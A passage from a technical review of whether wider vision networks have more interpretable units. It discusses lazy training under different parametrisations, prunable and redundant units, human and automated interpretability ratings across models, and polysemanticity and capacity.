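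Vyas and colleagues explain that, under the theory behind μP, all units in a sufficiently wide layer should behave like independent draws from one distribution that does not depend on the starting weights. If this holds for a unit's responses to all images, the theory predicts that a unit should be as likely to become a lamp detector in a layer of 2,048 units as in one of 512. The share of units that are detectors would stay constant, so their number would grow in proportion to width. The number of unique concepts would grow more slowly, because more units would match the same concepts.

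This is an inference from the theory, and Vyas and colleagues did not count detectors. The inference is consistent with the plateau in the widened AlexNets, but those networks did not use μP, and their plateau could have other causes.

### Were the 2019 CIFAR-10 networks becoming lazy?

Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained their CIFAR-10 networks with a version of standard parametrisation and a learning rate of 1/n. Yang and Hu predict lazy training under these conditions as width increases.

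A variant of the earlier calculation explains this. Each neuron in the penultimate layer receives about n inputs. Its output weight starts at about 1/√n, so a training step with a learning rate of 1/n changes each of its incoming weights by about 1/n × 1/√n. Added up over n inputs, these changes alter the neuron's activation by about 1/√n. The activation of a neuron in the layer of 2,048 should therefore change about 5.7 times less per step than that of a neuron in the layer of 64.

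However, many ordinary networks learn features with standard parametrisation. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes this to their finite width and to learning rates larger than the theory allows. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of such large learning rates to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Cross-entropy converts the output scores into probabilities, so the scores can grow with width without making training unstable. They find that finite width alone does not fully explain why these learning rates work.

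Haas and colleagues proved that, with cross-entropy loss, the learning rate can fall as slowly as 1/√n as the width n grows, and that the hidden layers after the first then keep learning at any width. They also trained fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide on digits and CIFAR-10, and the best learning rates for deep networks fell roughly as 1/√n.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also used cross-entropy, but training in their CIFAR-10 networks may still have been lazy. Haas and colleagues show that even with cross-entropy, feature learning fades as a network widens if the learning rate scales as 1/n, where n is the width. Gilboa and Gur-Ari followed this scaling when they went from 64 to 2,048 units, cutting the learning rate by a factor of 32. Scaling it as 1/√n would have cut it by a factor of only 5.7.

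Other evidence, such as the recognisable cars and horses in the wide network's activation atlas, suggests that the network was not fully lazy. The theory also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows to infinity. This network had 2,048 units in its penultimate layer and trained for about 39,000 steps, so small changes could have accumulated. Its 82% accuracy, well above the lazy VGG-11's, is weaker evidence because Chizat and colleagues cite a random-features method that reached 84.2%.

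The wide CIFAR-10 network was probably closer to lazy training than the narrow one, without having reached it. Some of its neurons may have looked unrecognisable because they had changed less during training, rather than because they shared learned features with many others. Comparing each neuron's responses before and after training would help test this.

However, lazy training due to a falling learning rate cannot explain all of the 2019 results, because single neurons were also less recognisable in the wide digit networks, which had the same learning rate as the narrow ones.

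*LpWM* (2026), a study of models that learn to predict their surroundings, uses μP to compare representations with 384 to 4,096 dimensions. Without it, using one learning rate at every width could make the effects of width hard to separate from those of training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives theoretical support for using the same learning rate across widths, but only for networks without non-linear functions. *LpWM* reports occasional exceptions in practice, so experimenters still need to check the learning rate at each width.

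## Extra units that are redundant or can be removed

Wide networks are usually at least as accurate as narrow ones, even when they have enough parameters to memorise their training images. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Frivolous Units* that this is partly because many of the extra units add nothing to what the network computes. Some could be removed, and others repeat information already in the rest of the layer. If so, a wide layer might contain many repeated detectors, or many units that match no concept.

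### Prunable and redundant units

A set of units is *prunable* if deleting them, and changing nothing else, leaves the network's outputs nearly the same. A unit is *redundant* if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the same layer. Researchers can also delete a redundant unit, but they may have to adjust the outgoing weights of the remaining units to compensate.

Casper and colleagues show that a wide layer can have redundant units without having removable ones, or the reverse. They start with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activations u and output weights θ, so its output is θ · u. They then double the width of that layer in three ways, none of which changes the output.

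| Extra units | Activations | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable and redundant | u, u | θ, 0 |
| Prunable only | u, v | θ, 0 |
| Redundant only | u, u | θ/2 + b, θ/2 − b |

Here v is a set of new activations unrelated to u and to one another, so no other units can reproduce them. The units that produce v can still be pruned because their output weights are zero.

The number b is large, say 100. If a unit has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 3, it contributes 6. Its two copies have weights of 101.5 and −98.5, so together they also contribute 203 − 197 = 6. Removing one copy would change the total to −197 or 203, so neither can be pruned on its own, even though a single copy with a weight of 3 could replace both.

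A wide network can also compute the same function as a narrow one without having any redundant or prunable units. Casper and colleagues give the example of inputs made of zeros and ones, in which the first digit is 1 exactly when the other N digits contain an odd number of ones. If the label equals the first digit, a network can compute it from that digit with one hidden unit. Another network could compute the label from the other N digits with 2ᴺ units, one for each possible pattern, all equally necessary. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether wide networks develop prunable and redundant units.

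### How the researchers measured them

Casper and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on artificial data. They multiplied the normal width by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4. They lacked the hardware to train an Inception-v3 above normal width, so for larger widths they widened only one of its layers.

They estimated prunability as the share of units they could switch off at random before the predicted labels of 20% of test images changed. Finding the largest removable set would take too much computation, so this test measures how dispensable units are on average.

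In convolutional layers, the researchers switched off single positions in the activation maps instead of whole channels. A channel that responds to lamps would lose its value at some positions but keep it at others nearby, which may be enough to detect the lamp. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many whole channels a network can lose.

The test also cannot distinguish idle units from units that each carry a small share of the evidence. Suppose a layer spreads the evidence for every class evenly over 1,000 units. Switching off a random 20% of them lowers every class score by about 20%, so the same class still scores highest and the label does not change, even though no unit was idle. In a layer of ten units with one unit per class, switching off two removes all the evidence for two classes. Wide layers could therefore be easier to prune because they spread the evidence over more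 units.

To measure redundancy, the researchers treated each channel as one unit and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. If a layer of 256 channels needs 100 directions, it has 156 redundant units by this measure. The measure could miss a useful detector, because a channel that responds only to a rare object may contribute so little variation that it falls within the remaining 5%.

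### Growth with width

The *gain*, g, is the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. Casper and colleagues expect a gain of 2 in an untrained network, because the number of each kind should grow in proportion to the size of the layer. A gain above 2 means these units make up a growing share of all units.

The table shows the range of gains in each group of experiments.

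| Networks | Gain in prunable units | Gain in redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet-56, CIFAR-10, true or random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet, different kinds of regularisation | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
| AlexNet, different initial weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| Fully connected networks, artificial data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

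The gain per doubling of width was above 2 in every case except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 trained on random labels. Going from a quarter of the normal width to four times the normal width takes four doublings, which multiply the number of units by 16. At a gain of 3.15 per doubling, the number of prunable units grows about 98-fold, so their share rises about sixfold. In the ImageNet networks, the number of redundant units grew only about as fast as the total number of units.

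When the researchers widened a single layer of Inception-v3, prunable and redundant units increased only in that layer. They found no consistent relationship with depth.

The number of units that were not prunable also grew, but it less than doubled with each doubling of width. These units can still account for most of the added units. Suppose 10 of a layer's 100 units are prunable and the gain is 3. After the width doubles, 30 of the 200 units are prunable. The number that are not prunable has risen from 90 to 170, which accounts for 80 of the 100 added units.

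*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) similarly found that wider models have a larger share of dimensions with very little activity. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) also found that widening a layer mainly adds directions with little variation, while the number of dominant directions levels off early.

### Initial weights and noise in training

The size of the initial weights affected which kind of unit AlexNet developed. Casper and colleagues compared Glorot initialisation, which sets the variance of the weights to 2/(inputs + outputs), with He initialisation, which sets it to 2/inputs. In a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the He weights have twice the variance. With the smaller Glorot weights, widening the network made it much more resistant to random ablation, while correlations between channels rose only slightly. With He weights, resistance increased much less,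 but correlations rose more. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve made little difference, so the variance seems to matter more than the shape of the distribution.

Dropout, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and altered training images had only modest effects. Both kinds of unit also appeared in networks that had memorised random labels, so their presence does not show that a network has learned anything that helps it with new images.

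Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, offer an explanation for such units. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, training gives them identical updates, so they stay identical. A unit whose weights are all zero also stays at zero with most common activation functions. Training on small random batches of images makes the updates noisy, and Chen and colleagues show that this noise can draw units into these states and keep them there. After training VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they found large clusters of nearly identical units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels rises from 256 to 512.

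Chen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, whereas Casper and colleagues saw no effect of the learning rate. The two results may be compatible, because Casper and colleagues multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor. This kept the ratio of the two constant, and in Chen and colleagues' theory the noise depends on that ratio.

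### Copies of single units or of whole groups

A unit can be redundant even if no other single unit duplicates it. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, studied redundancy between groups of neurons in the last hidden layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 512 neurons in that layer, a random set of about 100 was enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. Weighted sums of those 100 neurons' activations also reproduced the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly. The layer therefore held roughly five versions of the same information, which differed only by random noise.

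These copies appeared only in networks trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training images. Doimo and colleagues found none in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number. A random half of those neurons could not reproduce the rest. This fits Casper and colleagues' finding that the share of redundant units hardly changed with width in the ImageNet networks. It also suggests that networks have fewer units to spare when the task is harder.

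Whether a unit has a close duplicate may depend on its depth in the network. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) examined three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. In early layers, a replaceable channel often had a single near-duplicate, whereas in deeper layers it took a group of channels to replace one. The researchers also removed channels and substituted a weighted sum of eight others from the same layer. Where removal had done noticeable damage, the substitution helped in 84% of cases and typically undid about 69% of the damage.

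How much a channel revealed about the correct class was a poor guide to whether the network could do without it, so a clear detector can be easier to replace than an obscure channel. Safaai and colleagues compared channels that carried similar amounts of this information and found that more of the damage from losing a channel was recoverable when other channels reproduced it well, although the correlation was weak (0.22).

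### Are units in narrow networks easier to interpret?

Casper and colleagues suspected that prunable and redundant units might make wide networks harder to interpret. A prunable unit need not represent anything the task requires, and a redundant one may be a mixture of several features. They tested this with feature visualisation. They compared ResNet-18 at a quarter of its normal width with a version at four times its normal width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter of its normal width with the standard version. For each of 16 layers, they visualised eight random units from the narrow network and eight from the wide one.

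They scored each image by its *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σ (|V(i+1, j) − V(i, j)| + |V(i, j+1) − V(i, j)|)

Here V(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum covers all pixels and all three colours. A row with pixel values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, and a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has one of 3. The printed formula takes the absolute value after summing the differences, which would give both rows a score of 1, but the description in words matches the version above. The researchers took smoother images, which have lower scores, to be more interpretable. They repeated the test on the images' frequency spectra.

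For each layer, they ranked all 16 images by score and added up the ranks of the narrow network's eight. They then shuffled the ranks 100,000 times and calculated p, the share of shuffles that gave a sum at least as low. A p close to 0 means the narrow network's images were smoother, and a p close to 1 means the wide network's were. The table shows all four ResNet-18 blocks and five of the 12 Inception-v3 layers.

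| Layer | p, images | Total variation, narrow ÷ wide | p, spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, block 1 | 0.751 | 1.03 | 0.361 |
| ResNet-18, block 2 | 0.835 | 1.17 | 0.750 |
| ResNet-18, block 3 | 0.563 | 0.99 | 0.250 |
| ResNet-18, block 4 | 0.001 | 0.88 | 0.001 |
| Inception-v3, layer 1 of 12 | 0.982 | 1.24 | 0.989 |
| Inception-v3, layer 5 | 0.990 | 1.28 | 0.998 |
| Inception-v3, layer 10 | 0.010 | 0.86 | 0.443 |
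| Inception-v3, layer 11 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.288 |
| Inception-v3, layer 12 | 0.004 | 0.81 | 0.138 |

In ResNet-18, only the last block showed a clear difference, and it favoured the narrow network. Results for the Inception-v3 layers were mixed, but the last three favoured the narrow network. Casper and colleagues concluded that width matters in some layers but that narrow networks are not consistently more interpretable. They did not single out the late layers, where the pattern agrees with Gilboa and Gur-Ari's finding that single neurons near the output were less recognisable in wide networks. The pattern is weaker for Inception-v3 than for ResNet-18, because the spectra of its last three layers showed no clear difference.

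An image's smoothness is a poor measure of whether a person can name its subject. A sharp picture of a chain-link fence has high total variation, while a blurry mix of a cat and a car has low total variation. The differences in the late layers are also modest (12–19%) and could reflect a change in texture that doesn't make the subject easier or harder to name.

The samples are also small. Eight units are only 0.4% of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of the standard Inception-v3. If width had no effect, about one of the 16 layers would have a p below 0.025 or above 0.975 by chance. For the images, seven did, so chance is unlikely to explain all the differences. However, a standard correction for 16 tests lowers the 0.025 cutoff to about 0.0016, and only the last block of ResNet-18 has a p below that.

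The researchers also did not check whether the units with rough images were the redundant or prunable ones. Even a reliable difference in smoothness would not show that redundant or prunable units caused it.

### What redundancy does to detector counts

How redundancy affects the number and share of detectors depends on what the extra units do. Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 40 are detectors for 30 different concepts, and a researcher adds 100 more without changing the originals.

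| Added units | Detectors | Share of units | Unique concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40% | 30 |
| Exact copies of the originals | 80 | 40% | 30 |
| Units that never respond | 40 | 20% | 30 |
| Mixtures that match no concept | 40 | 20% | 30 |

Adding an exact copy of every unit doubles the number of detectors but leaves their share of all units unchanged. Adding as many silent units or mixtures instead halves that share. None of these additions increases the number of unique concepts.

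Some redundant units could still increase the number of unique concepts a layer detects. Fong and Vedaldi found that weighted sums of channels usually match a concept better than any single channel. An added unit that computes such a sum is redundant by definition, but it may also be the layer's first detector for that concept. The extra unique concepts in the widened AlexNet therefore don't prove that its wide layer held more information.

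A prunable unit can count as a detector as well, because Network Dissection ignores a unit's outgoing weights.

Deleting unneeded units might raise the share of the remaining units that are detectors. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested a related idea by removing individual weights from a ResNet-50 and retraining it after each round. The numbers of detectors and unique concepts held steady until about 83% of the weights were gone, then declined gradually as accuracy fell, so the weights that the network did not need for accuracy were not needed for its detectors either. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the original detectors still matched some concept, and about 70% of those matched the same one as before.

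Removing weights left the number of units unchanged, so the share of detectors could not rise unless their number did. Frankle and Bau suggest that removing whole filters might leave the same number of detectors in a smaller layer. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) removed whole filters in some of their experiments on GoogLeNet. They used an automatic score that reflects how similar the images that strongly activate a unit are to one another. Across all their pruned networks, the correlation between the average score and the amount of pruning was only 0.09. The score may not be a good test, though, because some networks that classified images almost at random also scored highly.

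## Human ratings of units in narrower and wider models

Casper and colleagues used the smoothness of an optimised image as a stand-in for how easily people can interpret a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this more directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using a task that tests how well people can predict a unit's responses. Other researchers later used the task to compare whole models, including two that differ mainly in width.

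### The forced-choice task

A participant sees two sets of nine reference images, one on each side of the screen. One set activates a unit strongly and the other activates it weakly. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear between the sets. The participant tries to pick the one that activates the unit more, so guessing scores 50%. Participants don't have to name what the unit responds to, so a unit that responds to the corners of rooms, for which Network Dissection has no label, can score as well as a lamp detector.

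Borowski and colleagues tested channels of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and measured each channel's response to an image by averaging the channel's activation map. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92% |
| Images optimised to activate the channel | 82% |
| None | Close to 50% |

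People did better with the photographs than with the optimised images and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average, although the photographs were meant only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, those without expertise did about as well as the experts. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimised image. With nine images of each kind, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images.

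Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, so these scores are close to an upper limit. They also report often being surprised that participants had found the right answer. Three participants stressed how much the weakly activating images had helped them. A person can sometimes choose correctly by noticing that one photograph resembles those images, without knowing what the channel responds to.

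The researchers recorded activations before the ReLU, and the weakest images are those with the lowest values. The ReLU would set the channel's output to zero for these images and many others, so whatever the weakest images have in common may matter little to the rest of the network.

### Nine models compared

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out whether larger models and larger training sets had made units easier to understand. One reason to expect this was that a model with more units should have less superposition, since fewer features have to share each unit.

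| Model | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Oldest and smallest, with 6.8 million parameters |
| ResNet-50 | Starting point for several of the comparisons |
| WideResNet-50 | More channels |
| DenseNet-201 | More layers |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Trained to resist adversarial examples |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | First trained on 400 million images |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer instead of a convolutional network |
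| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Transformer first trained on 400 million images |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional design, with 89 million parameters |

The researchers chose 84 units from each model by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty people judged each unit. Over all versions of the experiment, more than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses about 767 units. The researchers used the 76,000 responses that passed their attention checks.

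With real photographs as references, all nine models scored about 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues published the scores as a bar chart without printed numbers, but a later paper gives 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The other models were newer and larger than GoogLeNet, but none was easier to interpret, and ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B scored lower.

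If people know the answer in some trials and guess in the rest, a score of 80% means they know it in 60% of trials and guess correctly in half of the other 40%. Scores also vary widely between units of the same model, which the average doesn't show. To explain these differences, the researchers tested whether units are clearer if they respond to one small area of an image or to few images. Neither property predicted a unit's score well.

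### ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50

The study comes closest to testing width with ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50. They have the same number of layers and arrangement of blocks, but WideResNet-50 has more than twice as many parameters. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant difference between any of their models, so they found no sign that the extra channels make a typical unit much easier or harder to understand.

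However, the comparison is not very sensitive. Before the main study, the researchers decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice and chose the number of units accordingly. The standard deviation in their pilot was 15 points. If scores vary that much between units, the difference between two 84-unit averages has a margin of error of about 4.5 points (1.96 × 15 × √(2/84)), even before any correction for testing many pairs of models.

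Many of the sampled units also came from layers that are no wider in WideResNet-50 than in ResNet-50. The standard WideResNet-50 design doubles the number of channels in only the first two of each block's three convolutional layers. The third has the same number as in ResNet-50, up to 2,048 in the last blocks. The researchers drew units from convolutional layers, the normalisation layers that follow them, and block outputs, so a typical block has seven eligible layers, four of which are wider. If widening changed the scores in those four layers by eight points and did not change those in the other three, the model's average would change by only about 4.6 points, which the study could easily have missed.

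The study also measured the average clarity of units, not the number of clear ones, so a similar score for ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that a wider AlexNet had detectors for more concepts. It is harder to reconcile with Gilboa and Gur-Ari's claim that widening makes single neurons unrecognisable. But they widened a layer about a hundredfold in some networks, compared with a doubling here, and studied the layer just before the output.

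Finally, the study included only one trained copy of each model, so any difference between the models could be partly due to the random starting weights or the details of training.

### Less extreme images

In the main experiment, the photographs that people had to judge were nearly as extreme as the references. Out of about 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set, the researchers used the 180 that most strongly activated a unit as references and the next 20 as test images. A high score shows that people can recognise what a unit's top 200 images have in common, but those images make up less than 0.02% of the training set.

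Zimmermann and colleagues then repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme test images, but kept the reference images as extreme as before. They took the strongly activating test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. An image at the 99th percentile is still strongly activating by most standards, although about 12,800 images activate the unit more.

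Scores fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the 95th and 85th. A unit's score on the easy task also poorly predicted how far its score would drop. This agrees with Gale and colleagues' finding that a unit's top images can make it look much more selective than it is.

One defence of the units is that moderately strong activations might come from a separate kind of behaviour, which the reference images could not show. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses. This makes the defence less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could also have a smooth distribution.

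The harder task was not repeated on WideResNet-50, so the effect of width on most of a unit's behaviour remains untested. Two models with similar scores for their top images could still differ in how clear their weaker responses are.

### Optimised images as references

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested feature visualisations for the seven convolutional models. Real photographs helped people more than the visualisations did in every case. The robust ResNet-50 had significantly better visualisations than every other model except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still much more helpful. At the 99th percentile, people who saw only visualisations scored close to 50%.

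The researchers had to develop a new way to set up the optimisation for each unit, because the settings from earlier work, mostly tuned for GoogLeNet, did not work well for other models. The best settings sometimes differed between two units in the same layer. This is another reason to be cautious about width experiments that rely on optimised images, because settings that suit a narrow layer may produce worse images for a wide one.

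### Replacing people with a similarity measure

The experiment cost about $12,000, so testing every unit of a large model this way is too expensive. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

For each test image q, the method calculates

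Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak references

It then compares the strongly activating test image q⁺ with the weakly activating one q⁻:

p = σ((Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)) / 0.16)

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and σ keeps it between 0 and 1. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images. (The printed formula multiplies by 0.16. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplication could never give a score above about 0.65, and the reported scores are much higher.)

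Suppose the strongly activating test image has an average similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.2. The other test image has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so its Δ is −0.1. The two Δ values differ by 0.3, and p is about 0.87.

The researchers chose 0.16 to match human scores for 5% of the units from the 2023 study. For single units, the correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.80. They estimated that a perfect method would reach about 0.82, because human scores based on 30 answers per unit are slightly unreliable.

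The correlation of 0.98 between average scores covers 14 conditions, because the 2023 study tested two of the nine models in several ways. These conditions apparently include the harder tasks, whose much lower scores make a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the method can distinguish models with nearly equal scores, such as ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50.

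In a stronger test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the method to pick the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, none of which had yet been judged by people. They then recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

### Results for 835 models

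The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The average score per model ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units were about equally clear in most models. The averages differed mainly because some models had more units with very low scores, so a model can rank low even if it has many clear units.

Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Similarly, while a ResNet-50 was training, its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones. If so, a narrow and a wide network could have different scores partly because one is further along in training.

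*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, marks the nine models from the human study on a chart of average scores. From highest to lowest, they are GoogLeNet, CLIP ResNet-50, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, robust ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B and CLIP ViT-B/32. The averages cover nearly all of each model's units, so chance in choosing units cannot explain the order. But WideResNet-50 scores only slightly below ResNet-50, and the measure may not be accurate enough to show which of the two is clearer to people.

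The averages leave out units whose activation is the same for every image. These units make up more than 1% of the total in 89 of the models. If widening a network produced more of these units, its average would not fall, even though a smaller share of all its units would be interpretable.

### Wide and narrow layers within a model

Zimmermann and colleagues also sorted layers into five groups by relative width, which reduces the influence of differences between models, and compared the groups' average scores. Among convolutional and fully connected layers, wider layers had higher scores. The correlation across the five group averages was 0.94, or 0.70 when calculated from ranks. The relationship was weaker for batch normalisation layers, at 0.41 and 0.50 respectively.

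The researchers call this a hint that making layers wider could make a model more interpretable. They had predicted such a relationship from superposition.

However, they compared different layers of existing models rather than the same layer at different widths. Later layers have more channels in most convolutional networks, and they also tended to have higher scores, apart from a drop near the end. Depth could therefore account for some or all of the apparent effect of width, a problem the researchers acknowledge. There were also only five groups, and a random order of five would produce a rank correlation of at least 0.70 about 12% of the time.

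ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 have the same depth, and their order in the chart goes slightly against the pattern across hundreds of models. This comparison is fairer, but one pair is too few to outweigh that pattern. The same method could be used to score many pairs of networks that differ only in width, layer by layer, which would separate the two explanations.

### Answering by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the forced-choice task cannot fairly compare models because participants can answer by elimination. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. If one of the test images shows corn, a participant can choose the other without understanding what the unit detects.

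To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give little information about what activates the unit, so people who relied only on them should have scored about 50%. They ran this control on two of the nine models, ResNet-50 with 62 participants and ViT-B/32 with 46.

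| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Improvement over that baseline | 23 points | 27 points |
| Improvement as a share of the maximum possible | About 57% | About 57% |

Both baselines were significantly above 50% and differed between the models. Colin and colleagues subtracted each baseline from the original score, which reversed the order and put ViT-B/32 ahead.

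The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 could improve by at most 40 points, from 60% to 100%, while ViT-B/32 could improve by about 46. As the last row shows, both achieved about the same share of their possible improvement. Subtracting the baseline is also valid only if people still gain as much from the weak references when the strong ones are informative, which may not be true. The control is good evidence that raw scores are not comparable across models, but weak evidence that ViT-B/32 has clearer units than ResNet-50.

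Colin and colleagues did not run the control on WideResNet-50. Its baseline may be close to ResNet-50's because the designs are so similar, but even a modest difference could hide a real effect of width or be mistaken for one. The baselines of the two models they did test were 6.4 points apart, more than the 4.5-point margin of error for the difference between ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50.

The automatic score has the same weakness, because it also uses the weak references. In the example above, suppose uninformative images replaced the strong references, and both test images had a similarity of 0.35 to them. The values of Δ would be 0.05 and −0.1, and p would still be about 0.72. A high correlation with human scores does not solve this problem, since people can use the same shortcut.

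### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong image. In both, participants see an optimised image, nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, and heatmaps of where it is active in each. In one task they then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph, and in the other they describe the feature in their own words.

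The researchers used these tasks on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were *foundation models*, which are trained on large collections of images for use in many tasks. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in each model's final representation, rather than channels or neurons. The researchers favoured directions that mattered for classifying a varied set of photographs. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

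Clicks were scored from 0 to 100, and descriptions were scored on two measures. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches the feature's top images according to CLIP, where chance is 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are.

| Model | Training | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
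| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Models that were better at classifying images or outlining objects did not have significantly clearer features. Features were easier to interpret in models where they were active in small, well-defined areas, although six models are too few to separate this from other differences between them.

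ViT-B's lead on the clicking task depends partly on how the researchers made the heatmaps. With a second method, ViT-B scored 73.8, only slightly above DINOv3's 72.4 and CLIP's 72.2, and ViT-S fell below both.

The click scores also lack the common baseline that Colin and colleagues intended. A click on a pixel with the average heatmap value scores 50 points. If 70% of the pixels are below that average, as might happen when a feature is active in a small area, a random click scores only 40 points on average. The baseline is lower for more concentrated features, so this flaw cannot explain why models with such features scored higher.

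ViT-S and ViT-B provide another comparison of width, although they were not included for that purpose. Both have 12 layers, but ViT-S represents each image patch with 384 values and ViT-B with 768. The wider model did better on the clicking task and had higher agreement, while plausibility was almost the same. The sparse autoencoder for ViT-B also had twice as many directions (7,680 compared with 3,840), and more of them reappeared after retraining from a different random start (80% compared with 65%). Counting only those stable directions hardly changed the click scores. These results suggest that directions in a wider transformer can be at least as clear as those in a narrower one. They do not show that its single neurons are clearer, and they do not test convolutional channels.

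## Whether more neurons mean less mixing, and which neurons different models share

Zimmermann and colleagues expected wider layers to have clearer units, reasoning that if units mix concepts because a network has more concepts than units, extra units should let it separate them. A layer with 300 concepts and 100 units has to fit an average of three concepts into each unit, even if each concept uses only one unit. With 300 units, it could give every concept its own.

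Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, made this argument more exact by defining the capacity that a layer devotes to concept i:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction that represents concept i, and the sum covers all concepts, including i. A concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, while two concepts that share a single unit have a capacity of 1/2 each. In the toy model that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, each feature has a capacity of 0.4, and the total is 2, which equals the number of dimensions.

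When a layer lacks the capacity to represent every concept separately, the best allocation gives each of the most important concepts its own dimension, makes less important ones share, and leaves out the least important. Widening the layer could therefore give some concepts their own units while also making room for concepts previously left out. If these added concepts share units, the proportion of mixed units might not fall.

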